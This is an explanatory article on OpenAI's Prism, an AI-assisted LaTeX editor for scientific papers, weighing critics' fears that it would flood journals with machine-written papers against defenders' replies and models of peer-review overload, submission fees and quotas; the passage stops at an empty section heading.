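# Would OpenAI's Prism flood science with AI-generated papers? The criticism and the evidence

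## What Prism does and how a paper reaches publication

Prism is a free online editor for scientific papers with a built-in chatbot. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched it on 27 January 2026 and will close it on 1 January 2027. Critics feared that it would help people produce weak or fraudulent papers faster than other scientists could check them. Defenders replied that nobody needed Prism to write such papers, and that writing tools help honest researchers, especially those whose first language is not English.

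### The editor

Prism handles papers written in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting. The author types plain text mixed with commands, such as `\section{Methods}` to start a section or `\frac{a}{b}` to print a fraction. A program called a compiler then turns the file into a PDF. heise online's *Prism* explains that LaTeX is free and handles complicated documents, especially mathematical ones, much better than a word processor. But one missing bracket can stop the compiler, and drawing a diagram often means describing it line by line in code.

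LaTeX is standard in mathematics, physics and much of computer science, but most biologists and medical researchers write in Microsoft Word, so Prism, which is built around LaTeX, has little to offer them. Engadget's *OpenAI releases Prism, a Claude Code-like app for scientific research* overstates LaTeX's reach when it says that nearly the entire scientific community relies on it.

An author needs only a browser and a personal ChatGPT account to start. The chat box at the bottom of the screen connects to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write and edit prose, code and formulas. At launch this was GPT-5.2. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Prism* (2026), describes the model as having access to the whole project, including the equations, citations and figures. The author can ask it to draft a passage, revise one, or talk through a scientific problem.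 *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism*, an OpenAI help article, also lists proofreading, a search for gaps in the logic, and a ready-made "Paper Review" routine that comments on the manuscript.

A month after the launch, a librarian at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried each of these features and wrote about them in HKUST Library's *Prism*. The librarian imported a paper from Overleaf, the best-known online LaTeX editor, and found figures missing from the PDF. Clicking "Fix with AI" restored them within seconds. When the model proposed a change to the references or the prose, Prism showed it to the author with two buttons, Keep and Undo. This check depends on how carefully the author reads each change.

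Prism can also search for earlier work to cite, add the entries to the bibliography file and insert the citations into the text. The librarian asked Prism's "Agent", a mode that carries out several steps in a row, to find relevant papers the draft did not yet cite. It found five, all with correct links and accurate bibliography entries. The prose it wrote was much weaker, summarising all five articles in two sentences. The search also favoured papers that are free to read, so HKUST Library advised against relying on it as a main tool for searching or reviewing the literature.

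LaTeX formats the reference list automatically once the entries are in order, so the tedious part is collecting and cleaning them. Prism could do this using its own searches or Zotero, a program researchers use to store references. It supported individual Zotero libraries but not the shared ones that research groups keep.

Prism can also convert images to LaTeX, so an author can photograph equations or a diagram on a whiteboard and get back the code. In the Hong Kong trial, the model converted a screenshot of equations correctly and identified bold letters and letters with arrows as two notations for the same vectors. When asked to check handwritten chemical equations, it found that they did not balance and corrected them. Those inputs were short and tidy. Another early user uploaded an image of part of a paper and got back LaTeX full of errors.

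Co-authors can edit the same file at once and leave comments, and the owner decides who can edit the text and who can only read it. A surge of use overwhelmed the outside provider that stored people's work, and some users found that their files had reverted or vanished. OpenAI then moved saving to its own system and added periodic backups. heise online warned that because everything runs on the company's servers, authors must assume that OpenAI can see all of it, which matters for unpublished results.

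### What was new

Prism was new in how much it offered for free. Overleaf's free tier allows one collaborator besides the owner, limits compiling time and caps daily use of its AI features, according to HKUST Library's comparison. Prism removed all three limits. One researcher quoted in InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches Prism, a Free LaTeX-Native Workspace with Integrated GPT-5.2* (2026) valued the free projects and collaborators above the AI. Prism is also more convenient than an ordinary chatbot, which requires the author to paste in a paragraph, explain its context and copy the answer back. Prism's model already has the rest of the paper and edits it in place.

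Very little else was new. Chatbots had been writing and correcting English prose and LaTeX for years, and Overleaf had AI features too. OpenAI made Prism out of Crixet, an online LaTeX editor it had bought, which already had a built-in assistant called Chirp. The Hong Kong librarian judged the underlying technology "not groundbreaking" and compared Prism to the assistant Microsoft puts in Word.

Authors also did not need OpenAI for any of this. Chen-Zion (2026) describes how to use a phone to get a full article from Claude, the model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The user asks for a LaTeX file, and Claude writes it, runs the compiler, reads the error log and revises until it produces a clean PDF. Anyone who wanted a machine-written paper in 2026 had several ways to get one, which limits how much of any flood Prism could have caused on its own. Prism could still have had a smaller effect,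 because a free and easy tool may attract people who would never have set up the alternatives.

### A short life

OpenAI announced the purchase of Crixet on the day it launched Prism, and stopped offering Crixet separately. At launch, Prism's features were mostly for writing up a paper. On 4 March 2026 the company added Codex, its coding agent, and a newer model, GPT-5.3. Neowin's *OpenAI's Prism update adds Codex CLI for end-to-end research automation* (2026) reported that Prism could now run code, analyse data, generate figures, and inspect and revise its own output. An OpenAI spokesperson said the system would help scientists get "from raw data or ideas to a finished paper" more quickly. This update is more relevant than the launch to the worry about bulk production, because a paper needs results as well as prose, and Prism could now compute some of them.

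Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that six weeks later, on 17 April, Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science initiative, announced his departure. WIRED reported that OpenAI would wind Prism down and move its team of about ten to Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* linked the move to a plan to combine several OpenAI apps into one. The decision therefore looks like part of a wider reorganisation, and none of these reports attributes it to the scientists' complaints.

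OpenAI later set a closing date of 1 January 2027 for Prism. It will delete all data in Prism after that date, so users must export whatever they want to keep, according to the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 (*OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了*, 2026). The company also published a guide for moving to Codex.

Codex can do much of the writing work because it edits text files, and LaTeX files are text files. But it is less convenient than Prism for writing a paper. In *Prism-style LaTeX/scientific writing workflow is painful in Codex CLI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Linux user complained that the command-line version of Codex lacks a live PDF preview, an easy way to get from an error message to the faulty line, and a workspace shared with co-authors. (ChatGPT drafted the list for the user.) The user had also learned that LaTeX rendering would come to the Codex desktop app, which did not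 run on Linux.

Free access to the models continues in another form. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, dated 16 November 2026, OpenAI promised free ChatGPT to up to 200,000 researchers. They have to apply and qualify, whereas Prism was open to anyone with a personal account.

OpenAI's launch post, product page and help article give no number of users for Prism. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out what share of the year's papers were prepared with Prism.

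### From draft to journal

In many fields, the first step after finishing a paper is to post it as a preprint, a version that anyone can read before other researchers have assessed it. arXiv, the largest preprint server in physics, mathematics and computer science, is free for authors and readers. Its moderators, most of them volunteer scientists, check that a submission belongs in its category and looks like research, but not whether it is correct. A preprint can appear within a day or two and be cited from then on, even if no journal ever accepts it.

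The authors then submit the paper to a journal or, in computer science, often to a conference. Most journals charge nothing at this point, so authors who submit a hopeless paper lose little beyond the time they spent writing it.

An editor reads the paper first. Some journals employ professional editors, while at many others the editor is a working academic who does the job for little or no pay. The editor may reject the paper immediately because it is off topic, too slight or clearly flawed. This is called a desk rejection, and selective journals reject most papers at this stage. The decision can take minutes, but an editor has to make it for every submission.

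If the editor doesn't reject the paper, they look for peer reviewers, usually two or three researchers who know the subject. Reviewers read the paper over weeks or months, write reports and recommend that the journal accept it, ask for changes or reject it. Journals rarely pay them. They do the work out of duty, interest or the expectation that others will do the same for them, and they fit it around their own research. They rarely repeat the experiments, and many never see the raw data, so they mostly judge the paper as written.

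The editor decides based on the reviewers' reports. If the editor asks for changes, the authors revise the paper, and often the same reviewers read it again. After a rejection, most authors submit the paper to another journal, so one weak paper can take up the time of several editors and several sets of reviewers before it is published or its authors give up.

Once a journal accepts a paper, the publisher typesets it and puts it online. Publishers fund this work in two ways. The older way is to sell subscriptions to university libraries. The newer one is open access, where anyone can read the paper and the authors pay a publication fee, generally from a grant or a university fund. Fees range from a few hundred dollars to more than ten thousand at the most famous journals. A publisher that relies on these fees earns more when it accepts more papers, which gives it a reason to be lenient. But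 it also has a reason to protect its reputation, since authors pay for a name that other scientists respect.

Papers help their authors get jobs, funding and promotions, though the papers themselves earn them no money. A hiring committee with two hundred applicants cannot read everyone's work, and its members may not understand much of it, so they look at how many papers each candidate has published, in which journals, and how often others have cited them. A common summary is the h-index. To reach an h-index of 10, a researcher needs ten papers with at least ten citations each, so nine papers are not enough, however good they are. Funders use similar shortcuts. Some universities require a set number of publications for a doctorate or a promotion, and some have paid cash bonuses per paper.

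These rewards create customers for paper mills, businesses that mass-produce often fabricated papers and sell authorship of them. Paper mills were a growing problem before Prism appeared.

The critics also use two newer terms. "AI slop" means low-quality, mass-produced AI-generated content. "Vibe coding" comes from programming, where it means telling an AI what a program should do and accepting its code with little checking. Critics of Prism extended the phrase to papers. Neither term covers every LLM-assisted paper, which is any paper whose text a model helped write or edit. That category includes a paper by a chemist who asked Prism to correct her English as well as one that someone asked Prism to make up entirely.

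## What critics and defenders said about Prism

### "Vibe coding" for science

Will Douglas Heaven wrote in MIT Technology Review that Prism was "vibe coding, but for science", in an article that the blog cybertechmag reposted as *OpenAI’s latest product lets you vibe code science* (2026). He meant only that OpenAI had put a chatbot inside a program where scientists write papers, as software companies had done with the programs where engineers write code. Heaven asked whether Prism would make things worse for a science already "drowning in AI slop", but he thought it could clearly save researchers a lot of time.

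OpenAI had encouraged the comparison with vibe coding. Kevin Weil, the head of its science team, told reporters at a briefing that 2026 would be for science "what 2025 was for AI in software engineering", and OpenAI's launch post made the same prediction. But a vibe-coded app is tested at least once, when its maker runs it, and many of the mistakes show up when it crashes or does the wrong thing. A LaTeX compiler checks only the typesetting commands, so it will produce a well-formatted PDF even if the paper describes an imaginary experiment.

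Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Product Helps You Do ‘Vibe Physics’ Like Travis Kalanick* was much harsher. Kalanick, the founder of Uber, had not used Prism, but he had boasted in 2025 that his conversations with chatbots took him to the edge of what anyone knows about quantum physics. Gizmodo argued that he had discovered nothing and had no way of knowing it.

Ian Mulvany, an employee of a scientific publisher, agreed in *OpenAI PRISM* (2026) that nobody can vibe code science, but noted that OpenAI never claimed otherwise in its announcement. OpenAI wrote there that researchers lose time switching between editors, reference managers and chat windows. Mulvany tried Prism on his old master's thesis about supernovae. The files produced errors, the model fixed them, and the thesis compiled.

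Other coverage was neutral or friendly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts New Tool for Scientists in Push for AI Discovery* (2026) presented Prism as part of an effort to sell ChatGPT as a research aide. Heaven quoted two scientists who already liked GPT-5. Roland Dunbrack, a biologist at the Fox Chase Cancer Center, used it mostly for code, and Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley, called it "extremely helpful" for summarising articles. Neither mentioned using Prism. Weil told Heaven that he expected AI to contribute to "10,000 advances in science" that would otherwise have come later or never. That claim is about AI in general and doesn't answer Heaven's question about slop.

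Some early complaints were unrelated to bad papers. The launch-day thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, was full of jokes about the name, which Prism shares with the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Several commenters suspected that OpenAI wanted unpublished research as training data. The user vicapow, writing as one of the tool's developers, replied that users control whether their data helps improve the models. Information Today's *OpenAI introduced Prism, a free, AI-native workspace for scientists* reported that Anthea Stratigos, who runs the research firm Outsell, worried that OpenAI could take over part of what publishers sell by reaching authors first.

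The argument about the quality of science comes down to five testable claims. Critics said that Prism would lead to more papers, make weak papers look strong, spread false references and make fraud easier. The fifth claim, in Prism's favour, is that writing tools give researchers who are not native English speakers a fairer chance. At least one critic accepted a version of this claim.

### More papers

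Benj Edwards wrote in Ars Technica, as quoted by Information Today, that tools like Prism "could flood the peer review system" with polished papers that add little to their fields, while "the capacity to evaluate that research has not kept pace". One Hacker News commenter argued that scientists don't need help writing because they already publish more than anyone can read. Another, InsideOutSanta, expected AI-written papers to swamp journals, just as AI-written reports have swamped some bug bounties, schemes in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws.

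All of these are forecasts. The most useful testimony came from JBorrow, a journal editor and reviewer, who described on Hacker News a cosmology paper from someone whose listed affiliation was an undergraduate accounting course. JBorrow judged it "entirely vibe-coded and vibe-written", and wrote that papers like this had become "a significant fraction" of submissions and came from people who wanted to improve their CVs. Even a paper marked "submitted" counts for something on a CV, so these people can gain from sending a paper that no journal will ever accept.

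JBorrow posted this within about two hours of the thread's opening, when Prism had only just come out, so the accounting student had almost certainly used another tool. The story is good evidence that the problem existed before Prism, but it is no evidence that Prism made it worse.

The user lupsasca politely took up this point, replying that "You can already vibe-write slop papers with AI, even in LaTeX format", so nobody needs Prism for that. Lupsasca argued that Prism instead relieves honest researchers of tedious work. Lupsasca works with many students and postdocs and loses a lot of time to "LaTeX drudgery": proofreading, collecting references, and drawing diagrams in TikZ, the LaTeX drawing language.

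The handle matches the name of Alex Lupsasca, a theoretical physicist at Vanderbilt University who studies black holes. According to Axios' *OpenAI hires black hole physicist in broader science push* (2025), he was the first person to join OpenAI for Science, the team behind Prism. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that he was still with the company in January 2026, when he invited his former supervisor to try its in-house model. No public confirmation links the account to him, and the comment doesn't mention OpenAI. If he did write it, the enthusiasm for Prism came from inside the company. The argument that slop was already possible is correct regardless of who made it.

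This defense is also incomplete. When a commenter asked whether people couldn't already do all this with ChatGPT or a code editor, vicapow, another of Prism's defenders, said yes, but that many users don't want to install and learn several programs just to write a paper together. Most of them will be serious researchers. But OpenAI can't claim that Prism makes writing a paper much easier for newcomers and also that it makes no difference to how many bad papers newcomers write. The size of that difference depends on how many people wanted to write such papers but found an ordinary chatbot too much trouble, and that group is probably small.

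Mulvany reached a similar view. He pointed out that computer science conferences and arXiv were already changing their rules in response to machine-written papers, and that data-to-paper, a project that turns datasets into manuscripts, had existed for a couple of years. He wrote that Prism "might accelerate this trend" but would not start it. He also estimated that well under 35% of papers are written in LaTeX, which limits how much Prism could accelerate the trend.

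Editors' testimony deserves weight because editors see the papers that never get published. JBorrow's report of getting machine-written cosmology from accountants shows that at least one journal receives it. But "a significant fraction" could mean a tenth or a half, and it describes a single journal, which may attract more of these papers than most because it charges authors nothing. JBorrow also had to recognise the machine-written papers by reading them, and an editor who relies on reading will miss the good ones and may wrongly suspect some clumsy human ones. Editors also can't tell from a manuscript whether its author would have written it without a particular tool, so their testimony can't establish how much of the increase any one tool caused.

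According to Heaven's article, OpenAI told reporters that about 1.3 million scientists were sending ChatGPT more than 8 million queries a week on advanced science and mathematics, or about six queries each. These figures support the view that scientists were using chatbots long before Prism, but they don't show how many papers resulted or how good those papers were.

### Weak papers that look strong

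In the Techdirt article *OpenAI’s New Scientific Writing And Collaboration Workspace ‘Prism’ Raises Fears*, published on 4 February 2026, Glyn Moody argued that fake papers written with LLMs are often easy to spot because they lack sophistication and polish. He worried that Prism would probably remove those signs because it helps with every part of a paper.

Part of this is doubtful, because the prose in Prism came from GPT-5.2, and anyone who paid for ChatGPT could get the same prose without Prism. Moody's argument is stronger for the rest of the paper. Prism's model could process the equations, figures and bibliography together and make them consistent. A text pasted together from separate chats is more likely to contain errors that an editor can catch in a few minutes, such as a symbol that changes meaning halfway through or a citation that leads nowhere.

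Two Hacker News users described what happens when such slips disappear. Replying to InsideOutSanta, jcranmer recalled that LLMs first hit the "slush pile", the unsolicited manuscripts sent to book publishers, and then bug bounties and open-source software projects. In each case, more text arrived, and each piece took slightly longer to reject because it no longer looked like garbage at first glance. The user storystarling, who runs a small print-on-demand business, had seen the same thing. Simple filters used to remove the worst submissions, but the grammar and structure had become "technically perfect". A stronger AI model could catch the deeper faults, but running it cost more than the business could hope to earn on the book, so people were back to checking by hand.

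Those reports come from related trades, and a journal, unlike a print-on-demand shop, has specialists to consult. The cosmology paper JBorrow described counts against the strongest version of the worry. The editor called such papers "semi-plausible" but wasn't fooled by this one. JBorrow's complaint was that it wasted time. However, editors can report only the papers they catch, so this case doesn't show whether others get through.

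Gizmodo cited a 2024 paper in *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology*, published two years before Prism, that included an AI-generated picture of a rat with an enormous penis and too many testicles. If reviewers and editors let such an unpolished picture through, then some bad papers get published because nobody checks them properly, and better writing tools neither cause nor fix that problem. Gizmodo also cited a study by researchers at Berkeley and Cornell that measured how writing style relates to quality.

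Defenders valued the same polish because it can fix real errors. Zhivotovskiy said that GPT-5 sometimes caught mathematical typos in his papers. The user elashri had used LLMs for LaTeX and found them very good at catching typos, whereas the spell checkers in Overleaf and the browser had missed a few every time elashri sent a thesis draft to an advisor. LLMs can make these corrections whether or not the research is good, which is also the critics' point.

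JBorrow also thought the benefit was small. The editor wrote that the hard part of science is knowing what others have published and producing something new, and that writing it up is "really a minimal part of the process". Mulvany mostly agreed. He explained that when a lab writes a paper, it has to decide who counts as an author and how strong a claim it can make, and find where a student left the data eighteen months ago. A chatbot in a LaTeX editor can't help much with any of this. But for a person with no lab, no data and no co-authors, writing is nearly the whole job, so Prism may save the largest share of the work for the people JBorrow would rather discourage.

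### References to papers nobody read

During the press demonstration, an OpenAI employee had Prism find relevant papers, work them into the manuscript and write the bibliography. When asked about fake citations, Weil said scientists still had to "verify that their references are correct", according to Engadget, but that the tool could speed up the work.

Weil's statement is hard to fault on who is to blame for a false reference, since scientists have always been responsible for their own bibliographies. It is weaker as a reply to the worry about Prism, which concerns authors who don't check their references. Whether they will publish more false ones depends on how often the model invents them, and Weil gave no figure.

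Dunbrack told Heaven that the model "used to hallucinate references" but by then did so much less. In the Hong Kong librarian's trial a month later, all five papers that Prism found were real. Both findings are somewhat encouraging, but one biologist's impression and five references are weak evidence.

On Hacker News, the user ai_critic complained that half of OpenAI's demonstration video consisted of "finding papers to decorate the bibliography with". The employee in the video had Prism find papers that looked relevant and add them, rather than looking for papers to read and think about. Another user, olivia-banks, said that people should survey the literature before they start writing a paper, and reported being on a team that had removed a co-author who worked in roughly the way the video showed. That co-author had also handed in AI-generated text and a fair amount of plagiarism.

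This objection applies even if the model never invents a reference, because an author can cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. Weil's answer covers this too if "correct" means that the cited work supports the sentence, but then authors have to read what they cite, which takes up most of the time Prism saved. These errors are also harder to detect than invented references, because someone has to read the cited paper rather than just search for its title, and a bibliography doesn't show whether the author read it. A count of fabricated references will therefore miss most of what bothered ai_critic.

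### Easier fraud

Moody made the strongest claim about fraud, saying that features such as Prism's literature search, its handling of equations and figures, and its conversion of whiteboard drawings make it "extremely easy" to create complex fake papers. He cited an estimate that more than 100,000 fake biomedical papers were published in 2023, but said that AI had not produced all of them. Biomedical researchers mostly write in Word, so Prism was a poor fit for the field that the estimate covers.

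Critics' best-known example comes from Raphael Wimmer, a computer scientist at the University of Regensburg, who used Prism to write up an experiment he had never carried out. This took 54 seconds, according to a Nature article quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026).

At the launch, Weil said OpenAI knew that there were concerns about "volume, quality and trust", Engadget reported. He argued that the right response was to build AI openly into scientists' tools, in ways that "preserve accountability and keep researchers in control", because people would otherwise use it out of sight. His argument has some merit, since a scientist who would have used a chatbot secretly may find it easier to admit to using a well-known editor. But the launch post describes no feature of Prism that would show a journal how much of a paper the model wrote, or stop an author from inventing results. Keeping researchers in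 control also doesn't prevent fraud by the researchers themselves.

Moody wanted authors to disclose their use of AI, but he didn't want to ban the tools. He praised ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for rejecting papers that hide extensive use. A disclosure rule gives honest authors a clear standard and gives editors grounds to punish the dishonest ones they catch, but paper mills will break it.

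Some worthless papers are not fraudulent. In a Hacker News discussion started by bloppe, the user skissane suggested that two sorts of people write AI slop papers: those who don't care what they submit, and those who sincerely want to contribute but don't know what they're doing. The accounting student could have been either. Both sorts take up the same amount of an editor's time, but counting only fabricated data would leave out the sincere amateurs, while counting every bad paper as fraud would wrongly accuse them.

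### Fairer access

Moody conceded near the start of his article that LLMs can help researchers write more clearly and argue more logically, especially in a language that isn't their own. One reader asked "According to whom?" in the comments, which was fair, since Moody cited no source for the claim.

OpenAI made a broader case, hoping that a free tool would let more researchers take part in science "across institutions, disciplines, and career stages". It did not mention language in its launch post. Price matters most to people at poor institutions, some of whom also struggle to write in English. But a well-funded lab in Seoul may need only help with English, and an independent researcher in Ohio may need only a free tool.

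Prism was free, but it wasn't available everywhere. HKUST Library was pleased to see a free tool, but warned its readers that to reach it from Hong Kong they needed a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to connect from somewhere else. Prism was supposed to widen access, but researchers there, many of whom write their papers in a second language, had to get around a block to use it.

Some ways of limiting bad papers would also hurt the researchers whom free tools are meant to help. Bloppe proposed that journals charge a submission fee and refund it if they accept the paper. JBorrow, a journal editor, replied that their journal charges nothing to submit, publish or read, so that people such as doctoral students in countries with little science funding can publish there. Traditional journals, JBorrow said, usually charge about $3,000. azan_ noted that decent journals accept only 10 to 20%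 of papers, so most honest authors would lose their deposit. Prism's help with English would be no use to a student who couldn't afford to submit the paper.

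## Why cheaper writing could overload peer review, and when it would not

Two of the critics' claims are that Prism would lead to more papers and that it would make weak papers look strong. More papers would overload peer review if the supply of reviewers didn't grow to match. Making weak papers look strong would deprive editors of information, because they judge partly by the writing. A journal could have either problem without the other. For example, it might get no more papers than before but lose the ability to spot the bad ones.

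### What effort used to reveal

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how doing something difficult can reveal a quality that outsiders can't observe. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. If studying takes able people less effort, a degree may be worth getting only for them, so employers can use it to identify able applicants even if the course taught them nothing. Economists call this costly signalling. It stops working when the act becomes too easy to deter imitators.

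*Honest signaling in academic publishing* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to journals. In an invented example, a paper in a top journal is worth $1,000 more to its author than one in a lesser journal, and the top journal accepts half of the good papers it gets and a tenth of the weak ones. Submitting to the top journal is then worth $500 on average to an author with a good paper and $100 to an author with a weak one. If submitting costs $200 in time and effort, only authors with good papers submit, but if it costs $50, everyone does. In general, a submission cost C deters only authors with weak papers when pV > C > qV, where V is the extra value of the top journal and p and q are its acceptance rates for good and weak papers.

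The hurdles to submission that Tiokhin and colleagues list include waiting for a decision, writing a cover letter and meeting strict formatting rules. On their theory, the LaTeX chores that Prism took over had been keeping some weak papers away. They also consider the possibility that weak work takes more effort to present as compelling, which makes it easier to tell weak papers from strong ones. An LLM shrinks that difference in effort because it will write a persuasive introduction to either kind of paper.

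Tiokhin and colleagues accept that the time wasted on tedious paperwork may outweigh its benefit as a deterrent. Paperwork also deters a big, well-funded lab less than a lone scientist, because the lab can hand the chores to its junior members.

### How congestion feeds on itself

*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2026), by the biologist Bergstrom and the statistician Gross, models an elite journal with limited space and a mega-journal that publishes everything else. In the model, authors know roughly how good their papers are. They submit to the elite journal if the reward, multiplied by their chance of acceptance, outweighs the effort of submitting. If the reward is worth five times the effort, authors submit when their chance is above 20%. If it is worth ten times the effort, that threshold falls to 10%, so more authors submit.

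The extra papers then make reviews less accurate, because editors have to overwork their best reviewers or turn to less qualified ones. This gives weak papers a better chance of acceptance, so even more authors take the risk of submitting them. When there are several elite journals, authors send rejected papers to another one, and they learn less from a rejection when they know that reviewers are often wrong.

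Bergstrom and Gross's model doesn't include AI. They take the number and quality of papers as given and ask only where authors send them. AI could still start the cycle by making it easier to submit, for instance by reformatting a rejected paper for the next journal in minutes. The model shows how a small change can grow, but not how large a change any real tool has caused.

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) finds that making papers easier to write can overload peer review even if the number of researchers stays constant. In its model, an editor can see how ambitious a paper is, but not how good its author is. When ambitious-looking papers become easier to produce, weaker researchers imitate stronger ones. The editor can respond by demanding even more from the stronger researchers, but bigger papers take longer to check. Past a certain point, the amount of knowledge that reviewers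 can verify stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers then offer less time, because in the model they volunteer for the good their work does.

If the editor can observe quality directly, the result reverses, and making papers easier to write leaves verified knowledge the same or increases it. Achim also assumes that AI doesn't reduce the time reviewers need, and shows that better checking tools would ease the problem.

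### An invented journal

An imaginary journal shows how the two problems combine. It receives 30 good papers and 70 weak ones, but its reviewers can handle only 45. Its editors judge papers by their presentation and send 24 of the good ones (80%) and 21 of the weak ones (30%) to review, which fills the 45 places. Of the good papers, 15 have authors who are not native English speakers. The editors send 9 of these to review and all of the other 15 good papers.

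Now AI polish gets every good paper past the editors. More papers pass than the reviewers can handle, so the journal picks 45 of them at random for review. The result depends on how many weak papers also get past the editors.

| Invented case | Good papers past the editors | Weak papers past the editors | Good papers reviewed | Of these, by non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 21 | 24 | 9 |
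| Polish helps only good papers | 30 | 21 | about 26 | about 13 |
| Polish lifts weak papers to an 80% pass rate | 30 | 56 | about 16 | about 8 |
| The same, and weak papers double to 140 | 30 | 112 | about 10 | about 5 |

When polish helps only good papers, it does what Prism's defenders hoped. Non-native speakers get about 13 good papers reviewed instead of 9, and native speakers get 13 instead of 15. The two groups are also level in the other AI cases, but both have fewer good papers reviewed than before. If weak papers get the same polish and also double in number, non-native speakers get 5 good papers reviewed instead of 9, even though the tool polished each of their papers as they wanted.

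Once everybody has the tool, all authors can end up worse off, yet none of them could improve their chances by giving it up. In the worst case, a good paper by a non-native speaker has about a 32% chance of review if the author uses the tool to polish it. Without that polish, editors would pass only 60% of such papers, and the chance would fall to 19%.

More reviewing would help. For the non-native authors to get 9 reviews again, the journal would have to review about 52 papers if weak papers had only become more polished, and about 85 if their number had also doubled.

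### Testing the assumptions

Reviewing capacity isn't really fixed. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which review invitations more than doubled over eight years, while the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Twice the invitations at half the acceptance rate gives about the same number of reviews, so these figures suggest that the supply of reviews held steady or grew a little while demand grew faster. Reviewers were getting harder to recruit long before chatbots. Achim also cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals, where the share of invitations that led to a review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

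Journals could also invite a wider range of reviewers. In *Peer Review at Capacity*, Moreno (2026), a journal's editor-in-chief, recommends inviting more early-career researchers. Bergstrom and Gross point out that science outside the West has grown faster than its share of review invitations. They also note that because reviewing is unpaid, journals can't attract more labour in the usual way, by raising wages. In experiments, modest payments have sped up reviews, though pay might put off people who now review out of duty.

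*Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), a simulation of AI-driven submissions, produces huge backlogs partly because its journals never increase the number of papers they publish. According to the study, much of the backlog would go away if journals expanded in step with submissions, but they probably couldn't find enough reviewers to do so.

AI might even give reviewers more time, since most of them are also authors and could use the hours it saves them to review papers. They could equally use those hours to write more papers. In a survey that Achim cites, 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

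The random draw is less realistic, because an editor with too many plausible papers will probably look at who wrote them. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers who know each author's track record and can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. They check papers by authors with middling track records, because those are the hardest to judge by track record alone. As papers multiply, readers ignore more of these authors and trust more of the others without checking, until they check almost nobody. If a wrong result does twice as much harm as a right one does good, they end up believing any author who is right more than two-thirds of the time and ignoring everyone else.

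Kuhle cites an experiment on a paper that a Nobel laureate wrote with a junior colleague. When referees saw only the junior colleague's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only the laureate's. Unknown authors would therefore probably do better under a random draw than with a real editor.

The remaining assumption is that good writing used to indicate good research. It did to some extent. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that papers with more complex writing tended to have more merit before LLMs, but less merit when they were LLM-assisted. Even before LLMs, though, writing quality was a crude test. In the invented journal, it kept out six good papers by non-native speakers and let in 21 weak ones.

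*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) treats polishing as a rat race. A journal with a set acceptance rate takes the same share of papers however well everyone writes, so authors' efforts largely cancel out. On that view, editors lose a signal when polishing becomes easy, but authors avoid a lot of wasted work.

### Making authors pay, or choose

If submitting papers has become too easy, journals could make it harder again. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, compares the flood of papers to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a server by sending it more requests than it can answer. It describes a defence called "effort balancing", which means making each request take more effort from the sender than from the recipient. The obvious way for a journal to apply this is to charge a fee for each submission.

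Fees already exist. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, checked 500 economics journals and found that 113 charge authors to submit, with a median fee of $143. Among the top fifty, 68% charge, against 2% of the bottom fifty. (Fourie's own paper is LLM-assisted: the author credits Claude Code and Codex with help on the data, derivations and drafting.)

Theory gives some support to the refundable fee that bloppe proposed on Hacker News. In the invented $1,000 example, an ordinary fee keeps out weak papers and admits good ones if it is between $100 and $500. If the journal refunds the fee on acceptance, anything from about $111 to $1,000 works, because the journal keeps the fee for nine in ten weak papers but only half of the good ones. Such a fee would work best against the CV-padders JBorrow complained about, who don't expect their papers to be accepted.

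A deposit works badly on people who misjudge their chances. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a survey at a computer science conference where the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance and the real rate was about 25%. In the $1,000 example, someone with a weak paper and that much confidence would put down more than $2,000, while a realistic author with a good paper would stop submitting once the deposit reached $1,000.

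Fourie points out that a refund also doesn't help authors who can't pay the deposit. Waivers for poorer countries can help some of them. Another Hacker News user, pixelready, worried that journals would start rejecting papers for the money.

A fee at one journal may also just lead authors to submit to another. Fourie calculates that if half of rejected papers go on to another journal, with a limit of five journals, each paper generates 1.94 submissions on average. If all of them go on, a paper that every journal rejects generates five. A fee saves reviewers' time only if some authors stop submitting, try fewer journals or choose journals that ask for fewer reviews. Journals also compete for authors, and Bergstrom and Gross suspect that a journal that alone raised the cost of submitting would lose the best authors, who have good chances elsewhere.

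The alternative is a quota on how many papers each author can submit. Lawford finds that a fee selects better papers if all authors respond to it alike, but that a quota can do better if they don't. Authors who overrate all their papers may still know which one is best, and a quota relies only on that ranking. A quota also treats rich and poor alike, whereas a fee may have to be very high when papers are plentiful. Suppose a journal has room for two papers per author, and half the authors are twice as sensitive to a fee as the rest. In Lawford's model, once each author has eight papers to choose from, a fee high enough to hold submissions to that level stops the more sensitive half from submitting anything.

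A quota could stop the number of weak papers from doubling in the invented journal, but it wouldn't make them any less polished. It would also penalise a researcher who has several strong papers at once, and a paper mill could get around it by spreading its papers across many customers' names.

*AI and Publication Commons*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, suggests that journals able to detect AI use charge extra for it and pay reviewers. The surcharge would also fall on a chemist who used AI only to correct her English. For journals that can't detect AI use, the paper proposes a separate review track that researchers who used AI would choose for themselves.

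### Letting AI do some of the reviewing

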